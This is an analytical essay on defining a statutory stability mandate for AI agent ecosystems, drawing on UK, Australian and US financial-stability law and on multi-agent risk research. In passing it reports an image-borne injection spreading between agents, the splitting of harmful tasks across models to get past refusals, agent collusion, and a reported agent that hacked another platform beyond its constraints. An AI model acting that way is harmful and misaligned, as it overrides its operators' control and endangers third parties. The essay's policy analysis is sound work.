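# Defining a statutory stability mandate for AI agent ecosystems

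## What a stability mandate is, and what AI agents could destabilise

A stability mandate is a legislature's instruction to a public body to keep a whole system working, rather than to protect any one firm or customer within it. Familiar examples come from finance, where central banks and supervisors are responsible for the financial system as well as for the condition of particular banks. Companies have recently begun to give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems. Legislators may one day want a supervisor to keep large populations of these agents stable too. Whoever drafts that law will have to define what should be kept stable and against what threats.

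Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as General Manager of the Bank for International Settlements, measured the cost of financial instability mainly in lost output, because distressed banks and markets stop moving savings to the people who would use them. AI agents have no such common task. They answer customers, write code, place orders and release payments, and their failures can't be measured in a single unit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own name, imagine a single session in which an agent leaks credentials, misdirects money and breaks a compliance rule. They see no defensible way to weigh an exposed customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach against one another. A drafter who chooses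 which harm the mandate covers therefore also chooses what the supervisor will measure.

### The parts of a mandate

A one-line law might read, "The Authority shall protect the stability of AI agent services." That sentence is an objective, the part of a mandate that says what the body must protect or achieve. An objective does very little on its own, so the drafter also has to set a perimeter, which is the set of firms, systems or activities that the law covers. The drafter can describe a category, such as every company that sells agents to hospitals, or let the authority add firms one at a time by designation, a formal decision that brings a named firm inside the perimeter. The law also needs to give the authority powers, such as inspecting a model, ordering a developer to withdraw an update, or requiring users to keep a manual fallback. A trigger is the finding or event that must exist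 before the authority may use a power. Limits restrict what the authority can do, for example by setting a date on which an order lapses, giving firms a right of appeal, or excluding a subject from its control.

These parts can undermine one another. If the objective is to prevent security compromises from spreading, but the perimeter covers only companies that train models, the authority would be responsible for an attack that spreads through a third-party plug-in but have no power to stop it. If the trigger is "substantial economic loss", the authority could not act when people lost the ability to switch a system off, as long as nobody had lost money as a result.

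Regulatory perimeters are especially hard to draw here because knowledge about an agent is spread along a supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace the chain from the developer who trains the model, through the deployers who adapt it, to the user whose business depends on it. Developers know the model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, and the users who know those uses may never hear of the weaknesses. Because no one in the chain has complete information, a perimeter that stops at any one link leaves the supervisor with incomplete information too.

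### What counts as an agent, and as an ecosystem

Definitions of "AI agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products and required each to meet four criteria. The product had to do most of a task with little oversight. It had to pursue a high-level goal, which was checked by asking for at least three tool calls made without step-by-step instructions. It needed write access to a computer and a choice of tools, so that it could act on the world. It also had to handle vague instructions and new tasks. Reed and colleagues add a distinction useful to lawyers. The user sets the goal, while the agent works out the means, which may include recruiting other AI systems. A firm can therefore know exactly what it asked for without knowing which outside systems its agent will interact with.

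If a statute copied the four tests, the generality requirement would exclude narrow programs that do one thing very fast, including the trading algorithms that helped destabilise the American stock market in 2010. This is not a fault in the work of Staufer and colleagues, who were choosing products for an index, but a legislature worried about markets would need a broader definition.

An agent ecosystem is a set of AI agents whose actions affect one another, together with the models, platforms and protocols they share. Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle refund requests, a supermarket chain uses one to reorder stock, and a hospital uses one to book operating-theatre staff. Each agent comes from a different vendor. The three customers have never dealt with each other, and neither have the vendors, but all three agents use the same model. The model's developer ships a faulty update that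 makes the model swap days and months. The bank holds back refunds that are due, the supermarket orders for the wrong week, and the hospital double-books its nurses. All of this happens without any agent contacting another. If the supermarket's agent then queries the bank's agent about a missing refund, each agent's errors also start to worsen the other's.

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. This is strong evidence that the products depend on few suppliers, but weaker evidence that they would fail together, because each family contains several models and many versions, and a fault in one version may be absent from the next. The index also covers prominent general-purpose products and relies on public information, so it cannot show what share of all working agents would fail together.

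### Four candidate harms

Service outages are the most obvious candidate for a stability mandate to cover. Agents stop, or return unusable work, because a service they depend on has failed. This harms the firms that rely on them and those firms' customers, and an outage at a hosted model can reach all of them within minutes. Most of the damage is reversible, since work resumes when the service does, though a missed operation or payroll may cause lasting harm. Recovery would be slower at firms that no longer employ anyone who remembers the manual process. Reed and colleagues point to critical functions that all depend on a few cloud and model providers. Financial regulators already address this kind of concentration, in part by requiring firms to set their own impact tolerances (the maximum disruption to an important service that a firm must be able to stay within).

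In an economic shock, every agent may be running as designed while their combined actions push prices, credit or orders to levels nobody chose. Savers and workers who have never used an agent can bear the losses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as its example. The American stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading ran at almost eight times the previous day's volume. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs added to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Prices can recover quickly after such a crash, and exchanges can halt trading, but a shock that reaches lenders lasts much longer. Crockett cited International Monetary Fund estimates that put the direct cost of banking crises above 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases over 15 years.

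A security cascade is a compromise that spreads from one system or agent to others through shared software, credentials or trust. It harms people whose data, money or equipment the agents can reach. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Gu and co-workers in which one doctored image set off instructions that passed from agent to agent in networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, compromising a million agents would take about 20 steps and a billion about 30. Even after engineers patch the software and cancel the credentials, they cannot retrieve data that a thief has already copied.

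Loss of human control is the hardest of the four to define. Roughly, it means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it, though legal definitions vary. The harm could fall on the operator alone or on people everywhere, and it could happen within an afternoon or build up over years as organisations delegate more than they can check. Hammond and colleagues say that correlated and compounding failures could eventually lead to a loss of control, but they don't work through a case. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may escape constraints that keep it from its goal, and they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about OpenAI software that had hacked another company's platform by itself. Whether such an episode counts depends on whether the statute covers a temporary loss of control. It is doubtful almost by definition that people could reverse a loss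 of control, because they would have lost the usual means of doing so.

One event can cause several of these harms in turn. A developer that discovers a spreading compromise may have to switch its model off, causing an outage for its customers. The harm that the drafter writes into the mandate determines when in such a chain the supervisor becomes responsible.

Reversibility deserves more weight in that choice than it usually gets, because it determines whether a power to step in afterwards is worth having. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses. They calculate the expected harm from an agent by multiplying the probability that it takes a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the action's "blast radius", or how far it reaches. Severity is the magnitude of the harm multiplied by (1 − ψ), where ψ combines the ability to detect damage and the ability to repair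 it. If a mistaken order can be spotted and cancelled nine times in ten, ψ is 0.9 and only a tenth of the harm remains. If the agent has sent money irrevocably abroad, ψ is zero however good the monitoring, and only prevention helps. They prove that no budget for detection can meet a safety limit on irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it applies less to settings where a person must approve each payment before it goes out.

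### Sound parts, unsound whole

Bank supervisors were debating the difference between the safety of individual firms and that of the whole financial system long before anyone deployed AI agents. At an international conference of supervisors, Crockett gave deliberately stylised definitions of the two objectives. A microprudential objective is to limit the likelihood that individual institutions fail, and he thought the protection of depositors was its best justification. A macroprudential objective is to limit the costs to the economy from financial distress, which means limiting the chance that significant portions of the system fail. The difference has little to do with instruments, since supervisory tools act on individual firms either way. A law's objective, rather than its list of powers, therefore shows which kind of supervisor it has created.

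Crockett and his colleague Borio (2003, *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*) both compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. The microprudential supervisor cares equally about the losses on each security. The macroprudential supervisor cares about extreme losses on the whole portfolio, decides how much loss is tolerable, and then sets limits on each firm according to its contribution to those losses. Correlations between firms, which the microprudential supervisor can ignore, are therefore central to the macroprudential approach.

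Borio contrasts the microprudential view, that a financial system is sound if and only if each institution in it is sound, with the macroprudential view, that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is not necessary because firms can fail without doing much harm to others. Crockett showed why it is not sufficient with the example of a recession in which each bank sensibly tightens its lending. When all of them do it, the economy weakens further and their existing loans go bad. Similarly, a purchasing agent that stops ordering from a shaky supplier is doing its job, but if thousands of agents stop within the same minute, they put the supplier out of business, even though each one has passed its tests. Reed and colleagues expect agents trained on overlapping data to converge like this without any agreement between them. They also claim that correlated behaviour among humans is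 always intentional, but Crockett's example seems to contradict this. Agents would act faster than the banks, and perhaps more alike.

Achieving the microprudential aim also has a drawback. Crockett observed that the public tends to blame supervisors for any bank failure, which encourages supervisors to keep weak banks going. An authority responsible for preventing every agent outage would face similar pressure, and could end up supervising every customer-service bot in the country, leaving less attention for the shared systems those bots depend on.

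A simple calculation shows why it matters to look at the whole ecosystem. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of an agent outage in any year. If each firm runs its own model and the faults are independent, about one firm fails in an average year, and a year in which half of them fail is practically impossible. If all the firms use one model and the outages come from faults in that model, all 100 fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years. A third arrangement splits the firms almost equally among three models whose faults are independent.

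| Arrangement of the 100 firms | Each firm's yearly risk | Average number of failures a year | Chance that at least one firm fails in a year | Chance that half or more fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each firm | 1% | 1 | 63% | about 6 in 10⁷² |
| Three models | 1% | 1 | 3% | about 1 in 3,400 |
| One shared model | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |

A regulator who asked each firm for its own risk figure would get the same answer, 1%, in every row. The average number of failures would not help either. Incident counts would mislead the regulator, because the most dangerous arrangement is also the least likely to produce an incident. With one shared model, the chance of ten years without an outage is about 90%, so a supervisor who waited for incidents before acting would probably wait the whole decade. With separate models, that chance is about 1 in 23,000.

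The macroprudential case depends on damage growing faster than the number of failures. If 100 simultaneous failures did exactly 100 times the damage of one, the expected yearly damage in the example would be identical in all three rows, and a legislature concerned only with averages could leave the matter alone. Faster growth is plausible for many services. Patients can go elsewhere if one hospital fails, for example, but not if a hundred fail at once. If damage grew with the square of the number of firms that fail together, the expected yearly damage would be about 2 units with separate models, 34 with three and 100 with one. For other services, faster growth is doubtful. A hundred marketing agents failing on the same day may do no more harm than a hundred failing on different days, and a law that ignored this would cover a great deal of trivial software.

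Real firms fall somewhere between the rows. Suppose 0.9% of each firm's 1% risk comes from its own wiring and credentials and 0.1% from the shared model. All 100 firms still fail together about once in a thousand years, and adding another 900 firms doesn't make that any rarer. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that, for a fleet of agents on a common model, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a fixed level, however large the fleet grows. This effect is well established, but its size is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their own numbers are illustrative, and they regard estimating the real ones from deployment data as an open problem.

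Using a variety of models does not remove all common exposure either. Developers draw on overlapping training data, which Hammond and colleagues expect to give different models some of the same weaknesses, so the middle row assumes more independence than is likely. Nagaraj and Lee describe another channel that does not depend on the models. If agents defer to one another more heavily when conditions worsen, they start to move together even though each runs on different software. A cap on any one developer's market share would not address that channel.

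An objective that refers only to "systemic risk" would be too vague. Borio noted that banking authorities often listed preventing systemic risk among their aims, but that the notion was vague enough to cover situations with no significant cost to the real economy. The term also covers two different mechanisms. In one, a single failure spreads, as in a security cascade. In the other, many parties depend on the same thing and it breaks. Crockett thought that the costly episodes in finance came more often from shared exposure than from the knock-on effects of one failure. Separating firms from one another stops a spreading compromise but does nothing about a faulty model that all of them use.

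### What a test of one agent misses

The outage example doesn't depend on interaction between agents, but much of what could go wrong in an ecosystem does. The fullest catalogue of these failures is a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues, with several dozen contributors. They sort failures by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate. Agents with different goals can fall into conflict, which the report defines broadly as any outcome in which agents miss out on mutual gains. Agents that ought to compete can collude, for instance by keeping prices high. The report also lists seven underlying risk factors: private information, network structure, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulties of commitment and trust, goals or capabilities that emerge only in a group, and security holes that open up between agents.

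Their small driving experiment shows how two well-behaved agents can fail as a pair. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on the Indian convention of moving left. When both drove on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, against 2 of 40 for the untrained models. Each trained model would have passed a licensing test in the country whose convention it had learned, because the fault appears only when the two interact.

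Small errors can also accumulate along a chain of agents. The same group had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite checked how many factual questions about the original could still be answered from the text. The score began at about 96% and had fallen below 60% by the eighth rewrite. A supervisor who inspected any one rewriting agent would have found a slight loss of accuracy and no reason to intervene.

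Safeguards that hold in each model can fail when someone combines models. Hammond and colleagues report work by Jones and co-workers, who split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one that does not. Individual models succeeded at generating vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Both developers could still truthfully certify their products as safe. Liability and inspection usually attach to a single product or firm, so they could miss a danger that comes from the combination.

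All these experiments used models that were old by 2026, so the percentages don't show how often today's agents fail. Better models may well negotiate a driving convention or preserve the facts of an article, but they would not obviously prevent task splitting, which exploits a difference between models, or a repeat of the flash crash, in which the programs were already doing what their owners wanted. Some of the catalogue was speculative even when it appeared. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that they knew of no example among advanced AI agents of goals or capabilities that emerged only in a group and posed an obvious risk.

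Hammond and colleagues mainly propose testing and monitoring agents together, through simulated populations, adversarial tests with several agents at once, and monitoring of whole networks. Each developer sees only its own agents, so no single developer is well placed to do this, which is an argument for giving the power to a public body. Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way from one AI system alone. A mandate limited to the interaction failures they catalogue would therefore omit the case in which a single powerful system escapes its operators' control, which is a large part of what people mean by loss of control.

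## The Bank of England's financial stability objective

Borio complained that "systemic risk" was too vague to guide banking authorities, yet the British Parliament later built a macroprudential mandate on it. The *Bank of England Act 1998* gives the Bank an objective to "protect and enhance the stability of the financial system of the United Kingdom". The Act does not define stability, but Parliament narrowed the term by other means and tightly restricted what the Bank can do to pursue the objective.

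Parliament added the objective to the *Bank of England Act 1998* in 2009, after the banking crisis. At first, it required the Bank only to "contribute to protecting and enhancing" stability, a standard the Bank could have met by doing its own part well even if the system collapsed. Parliament dropped the words "contribute to" in April 2013, when the Bank took on a larger role in regulation. The Bank must still aim to work with the Treasury (the finance ministry) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave.

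### How the Act narrows the term

Most of the narrowing is in section 9C, which sets the duties of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, appoints five of its 13 members. The Committee's main responsibility is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that threatens the stability of the whole UK financial system or a significant part of it. This definition is circular because applying it requires already knowing what stability means.

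The examples given with the definition are more helpful. Systemic risks include those that come from the structure of markets, such as connections between institutions, and from the way risk is distributed within the sector. They also include unsustainable levels of debt, credit growth or leverage (borrowing relative to a firm's own funds). All of these can build up while every bank is profitable and every payment clears, so the list directs the Committee to act before a crisis. Because the list is only illustrative, the Bank could begin studying AI trading agents without a new objective from Parliament.

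Section 9C also gives the Committee a secondary aim, to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. This aim ranks below stability because the section makes it "subject to that". Under a separate, stricter limit, the stability objective does not require or authorise the Committee to act in a way that it thinks would significantly harm the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. Suppose the Committee wanted banks to hold much more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. It could go ahead if it expected lending to dip for a year and then recover, but not if it expected banks to be permanently less able to finance businesses, however much safer they became. The test depends on the Committee's own opinion, so an outsider would probably struggle to prove a breach.

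Parliament defined the Committee's powers much more exactly than its objective. The Committee can give binding directions only to the FCA and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. A direction can require only types of measure listed in a Treasury order, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. In an emergency the Treasury can make the order first, but it lapses after 28 days without that approval. A direction can apply to a class of firms but never to a single named firm. The Committee can also make recommendations to anyone, and it can require the two regulators either to follow a recommendation or to explain why they have not. An open objective is much less dangerous alongside a short list of powers, so a drafter who copied only the objective would lose that protection.

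### Letters, replies and reports

At least once each calendar year, the Treasury must make recommendations to the Committee about how to understand its financial stability objective. The Committee must respond to each recommendation in writing, either reporting what it has done or will do, or giving its reasons for not acting. The Treasury must publish the recommendations and responses and lay them before Parliament. HM Treasury's *Remit and Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2020), a letter from the Chancellor to Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank, is a typical example of these recommendations.

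The Treasury has more control over monetary policy than over financial stability. Under section 12 it can define price stability, and the Bank must work to that definition. On financial stability it can only make recommendations, which the Committee can reject if it gives reasons. Because financial stability is undefined, the Committee has more freedom than the officials who set interest rates.

Chancellors can also use the letters to widen the Committee's attention, as they did with climate change. In its December 2025 reply, the Committee welcomed an exercise to test the resilience of private markets, where companies raise money away from public exchanges (Bank of England, 2025). Section 9C does not mention private markets, but the Committee could take them up without an amendment by Parliament because they had become an important source of company funding.

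The Committee must publish two financial stability reports a year, giving its view of the system's condition, weaknesses and outlook. After each report, the Governor and the Chancellor must meet to discuss it, and the Treasury publishes a record of the meeting. The Bank must also publish a record of every Committee meeting within six weeks, including any decision to take no action and the reasons for it. This requirement modestly counters inaction bias, the tendency of supervisors to hold back because people see the drawbacks of acting but not the harm it prevents.

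Accountability for results is weaker. The Committee assesses in its own reports how far it has achieved its objectives. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies, can examine how efficiently the Bank uses its resources but may not question the merits of the Committee's policy decisions. Parliament and the Chancellor have no agreed measure by which to judge the Committee's success.

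### Why leave it undefined?

The Act gives no reason for the omission, but the arguments were being discussed when ministers were planning the Committee. The fullest account is the BIS's *Central bank governance and financial stability* (2011), by a study group of central bankers that included Paul Tucker of the Bank of England. The group found that fewer than half of central bank laws mentioned a financial stability objective, although all 28 central banks that answered a 2006 survey believed they were responsible for financial stability.

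The group thought this gap was a problem. Measures that restrain lending are most useful when the economy looks healthy, but they are also least popular then, and officials without a clear duty may not dare to take them. These officials can also expect blame for failing to act if a crisis comes and for imposing needless costs if it doesn't. An explicit mandate would help with both problems.

But the group advised against putting much detail into legislation. A precise objective might rule out a measure that later turned out to be necessary, or force officials to consult lawyers during a crisis. A promise to ensure stability that set no limit on how far the state would protect investors from rare disasters could encourage them to take more risk. Crises are also infrequent and hard to predict, so nobody could be confident of having listed the right warning signs. The group preferred to put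 the highest-level aims in statute and leave their interpretation to documents that officials can revise, such as the planned Treasury remit.

The group also offered some evidence that statutory wording affects behaviour, drawn from a 2009 survey of 35 countries that sorted policy instruments into four categories. Emerging economies whose laws gave the central bank an unqualified stability objective used 2.3 of the categories on average. Those with a qualified objective used 2.0, and those with little or no objective used 1.4. No advanced economy in the survey had an unqualified objective. Those with a qualified one used 0.6 on average, and those with little or none used 0.5. These are small differences in a small sample, and a legislature that writes a strong objective may already favour intervention. The figures also measure only how many categories of instrument central banks used, not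 whether using them was wise.

Yves Mersch (2018), then a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, was more worried about the drawbacks of vagueness. In *Financial stability and the European Central Bank*, he called financial stability a "protean concept". Anyone could check whether the ECB had kept inflation below, but close to, 2%. For financial stability, it aimed to prevent systemic risk, meaning the risk that financial services become so impaired that growth and welfare may suffer materially. Mersch argued that citizens cannot easily hold independent experts to that standard. Stability policy also involves stronger choices about who gains and loses. A cap on mortgages relative to income, for instance, may protect banks at the expense of buyers without family money. He concluded that politically accountable bodies should have ultimate responsibility, and that independent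 central banks might be better suited to advising.

Mersch had an institutional interest in this conclusion, because he wanted to protect the priority of price stability and the ECB's independence, but his point about accountability is still hard to answer. The British arrangements address only part of it, because the letters involve an elected minister but do not set a standard for judging the Bank's performance.

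In *Defining Financial Stability* (2004), Garry Schinasi, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, tried to supply the missing definition. He proposed that a financial system is in a "range of stability" when it helps the economy to perform and can dissipate imbalances, whether they come from within or from an unexpected shock. He defined stability rather than instability because officials who aim only to avoid crises might sacrifice too many of the benefits of finance. He also judged disturbances by their consequences for the real economy, so the closure of a bank or a sharp fall in share prices need not threaten stability.

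Schinasi compared stability to health, which has many degrees and normal states, and said that a stable system may sometimes run on a "spare tire". He imagined setting the limits of this range with measurable variables, such as bank capital and the volatility of interest rate spreads, and suggested choosing them through statistical work on past episodes. Until someone sets those limits, a court or committee using his definition would know what to look at but not when to act. By adopting it, Parliament would have gained a clearer link to the real economy, but not the yardstick that Mersch found missing. Agencies can also write their own definitions, as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council did in 2023.

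### Australia puts the role into law

For decades, the Reserve Bank of Australia had no statutory financial stability objective, not even an undefined one. According to the RBA Review (2023), people widely accepted that the bank had financial stability responsibilities, but the only ones set in law were those of its Payments System Board. The BIS group had traced the bank's stability role to a minister's statement of 1998. An agreement between the Treasurer and the Governor listed financial stability among the bank's "broad objectives", but the Reserve Bank Act 1959 did not. Neither document was explicit about how stability should influence interest rates, even though the bank had cited financial risks as a reason for some decisions.

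The same Act did have one very open-ended objective, to contribute to "the economic prosperity and welfare of the people of Australia". The Review found two readings of it. It could simply sum up the purpose of the bank's other objectives, stable prices and full employment, or it could be a separate aim that let the board trade those objectives off against anything else it thought relevant to welfare. The bank had made comments that supported both readings. The Act had no list of examples or ranking to narrow the phrase, so the extent of the bank's discretion remained unsettled.

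The Review recommended that the Act make the central bank responsible for contributing to financial system stability in cooperation with other agencies, especially the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). APRA supervises banks and already had an explicit stability mandate. According to *Financial stability at forefront of monetary policy*, from the news service Banking Day, the Review's reason was that the central bank's contribution needed a "clear statutory basis". This argument supports putting an objective in law but leaves open whether the law should define it, so it is compatible with the BIS group's warning against too much detail.

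Australia's Parliament amended the Reserve Bank Act in 2024. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Role of the Reserve Bank* describes the change as formalising a longstanding responsibility for "contributing to the stability of the Australian financial system". The bank's progress report *An RBA Fit for the Future* (2025) lists updates to the agreement with the Treasurer alongside the new legislation, so Australia also supplements its statute with a more flexible document. "Contributing" resembles the weaker British wording of 2009. It suits Australia because APRA holds the power to change banks' behaviour directly, and an objective to ensure stability would have made the central bank answerable for APRA's decisions.

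### The functions of an agent ecosystem

Officials can work without an agreed definition of financial stability because they largely agree on what the financial system is for. A 2009 Bank of England paper, cited in the BIS report, lists payment services, credit supply and insurance against risk. Germany's Bundesbank had a very similar list, and Schinasi describes much the same functions. When a bank fails, officials can therefore check whether households and businesses can still make payments, borrow and insure themselves. If they can, the system is probably stable, whatever has happened to the bank's shareholders.

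A legislature could replace "financial system" with "AI agent ecosystem" in section 2A, but the new objective would have much less content. After the faulty update that makes a shared model swap days and months, every agent still runs and every message arrives, so a supervisor who monitored only the agents would find nothing wrong. The damage appears elsewhere, in banks' refunds, shops' stock deliveries and hospitals' operating theatres. Agents do whatever work their users give them, so a full list of their functions would soon become a list of everything the economy does.

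A usable list would have to be shorter. One candidate is the completion of essential work that users can no longer do by hand at short notice, which would cover most serious outages and the faulty update. Another is dependable authority, meaning that a business receiving an order from an agent can trust that the agent's owner permitted it. This may be the closest counterpart to a payment system, because dealings between strangers' agents depend on it. A security cascade could destroy it quickly. Neither function covers an economic shock in which agents finish every task and stay within their permissions but together crash a market. For that, the drafter would need something like Schinasi's link to the real economy.

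Human control is the hardest item to fit into such a list, because it is a condition that must hold while agents work rather than a service they provide. Adrian Orr, then deputy governor of New Zealand's central bank, similarly defined financial stability by a precondition, that the system adequately identifies, allocates, prices and manages its risks. The BIS group remarked that the then-recent crisis had shown such preconditions to be extremely difficult to monitor. A supervisor of agents would have the same difficulty, since an operator may not discover that it has lost control until it tries to stop the agent.

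An objective to keep essential services running could also make a supervisor reluctant to switch off a dangerous model. Britain addresses this problem for banks through the Banking Act 2009, which lets the authorities move a failing bank's business to another bank or to a temporary "bridge" bank so that its services continue. Moving thousands of users to another model overnight would be harder because each would have to rebuild and retest its tools and permissions. The replacement might also share the same weakness.

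The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of AI models and the harm they could do to public health, safety and other interests, and it does not list functions that must continue. A legislature that adapted the British text without adding such a list would leave the supervisor, or the minister who writes the yearly letter, to decide which functions to protect.

The British growth limit would need particular care in an AI mandate. Requiring hospitals to keep a manual fallback costs money but leaves the AI industry's long-run capacity intact. A measure against loss of control, however, might hold back the most capable models for years, and a supervisor bound by a copy of the limit could conclude that it had no authority to order such a measure. The supervisor could argue that an uncontrollable system would damage growth far more, but it would have to reach that view before any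 damage had occurred.

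## The US Financial Stability Oversight Council and an undefined threat

The United States also made a public body responsible for financial stability without defining the term, and it gave that body the power to single out individual firms, which the Bank of England's committee lacks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. Two years earlier the government had rescued AIG, an insurance group whose losses on derivatives threatened banks in several countries. Congress wanted the council to identify any firm that posed a similar threat and put it under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The council designated four firms in 2013 and 2014. By late 2018 none of them was still designated, and the council has designated no other firm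 since, although the statutory wording that creates the power has not changed.

### What the statute requires

Section 112 of the Act gives the council three purposes. It must identify risks to financial stability, including any that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace". It must promote market discipline by ending the expectation that the government will cover the losses of investors in large firms. It must also respond to emerging threats to the financial system.

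Section 113 lets the council designate non-bank financial companies, such as insurers and finance houses, under either of two tests. The distress test is met if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The activities test is met if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose that threat, even if its finances are healthy. The council based all four of its designations on the distress test.

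The council must consider ten factors, plus "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate". Some of the ten concern the firm's own weaknesses, such as its leverage and reliance on short-term funding. Others concern its importance to the rest of the economy, including its dealings with other large financial firms and its lending to households, businesses and low-income communities. The council must also consider how much regulators already oversee the firm. The statute gives no weights or thresholds for these factors. The list includes neither the probability that a firm will get into trouble nor the cost of designating it, and both omissions later became issues in court.

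A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving (seven if all ten are in office), including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council. A president who opposes designations can therefore prevent them by choosing a Treasury secretary who agrees. The Federal Reserve supervises designated firms and sets prudential standards for them, such as rules on capital and liquidity. A firm can ask for a hearing before the final vote and sue afterwards, and the council re-examines each designation every year.

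The Act does not define a "threat to the financial stability of the United States". It leaves open how much damage counts and how likely the damage has to be. The council tried to fill this gap in 2012 with guidance saying it would find a threat where a firm's trouble would impair financial intermediation (the channelling of savings to borrowers) or the working of markets severely enough to cause significant damage to the broader economy.

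### Four designations and a lawsuit

The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurer Prudential that September and MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, in December 2014.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, an account of the case by a business lobby that backed MetLife, lists two channels of harm the council relied on. Firms with exposures to MetLife could lose money if it got into distress, and MetLife might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for everyone else. The council did not estimate how likely any of this was. It saw its task as assuming distress and asking what would follow.

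FSOC (2015) defended this approach in its court brief, arguing that the Act required no preliminary analysis of MetLife's vulnerability and that the council had properly declined to weigh the economic effects of designation. There is a sound reason to assume distress, since a supervisor who waited until a large insurer looked shaky would have to designate it in the middle of a panic, and the announcement could make the panic worse. The weakness is that almost any very large firm looks dangerous once you assume its collapse.

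Only MetLife sued, and it had to show that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Many people expected it to lose. On 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation, calling the process "fatally flawed", as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported.

Judge Collyer's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) relied heavily on the council's own guidance. In 2012 the council had said that parts of its analysis would assess a firm's vulnerability to distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress. It had also defined a threat as significant damage to the broader economy, but it never projected damage on that scale from MetLife's failure. An agency may change its reading of a statute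 if it explains why. Collyer wrote that the council "insists that it changed nothing. But clearly it did so," a passage quoted in American Banker's *Damning Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council*.

The remaining ground was the council's failure to consider the cost to MetLife. The council argued that this cost was not a "risk-related" factor because it had no bearing on whether MetLife's distress could endanger the financial system. The judge disagreed, following a 2015 Supreme Court ruling against the Environmental Protection Agency. As the law firm Dechert explained in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, she reasoned that a council that ignored cost could not know whether designation did significantly more harm than good. Congress had probably written "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate" to widen the council's discretion, but the judge limited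 that discretion partly on the basis of the word "appropriate".

The ruling was narrower than its tone suggests. The district court granted MetLife's motion on some counts and denied it on the rest. The judge did not strike down section 113 or find that MetLife was safe, so the council could have started again with a fuller explanation. Jack Lew, then Treasury secretary and chair of the council, objected that the ruling imposed a cost-benefit analysis the Act did not require. In an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2016), the law professor Hal Scott replied that the council had broken its own rules, not rules invented by the court. His reply is convincing on vulnerability, which the guidance had covered, but it doesn't answer Lew's objection about cost. No higher court settled that point, because the government, which had appealed in 2016, dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a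 new president.

The council voted to release the other three firms. GE Capital had sold most of its lending businesses when the council released it in June 2016. AIG had shrunk to about half its pre-crisis size when it was released in September 2017. Prudential, the last firm still designated, had not shrunk in the same way when the council released it in October 2018.

### The same words, read three ways

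The council replaced its 2012 guidance in 2019, under President Trump, and replaced that version in November 2023, under President Biden. On 25 March 2026, with Trump back in office, it proposed to restore most of the 2019 version. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), describes how the three approaches differ.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
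| Must the council first try to deal with the risky activity across all firms? | Yes, with designation only in rare instances | No | Yes |
| Must the benefits of designation justify its costs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the council assess how likely distress is? | Yes, under the distress test | No | Yes, under the distress test |
| How much harm amounts to a threat? | Severe damage to the broader economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's support for economic activity | Severe damage to the broader economy |

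In its 2023 framework, the council described financial stability as the financial system's resilience to events or conditions that could impair its ability to support economic activity. For designations, it interpreted "threat" as events or conditions that could "substantially impair" that ability. This is close to the link Schinasi wanted between financial stability and the real economy, and it has the same drawback, because the council never said how much impairment was substantial.

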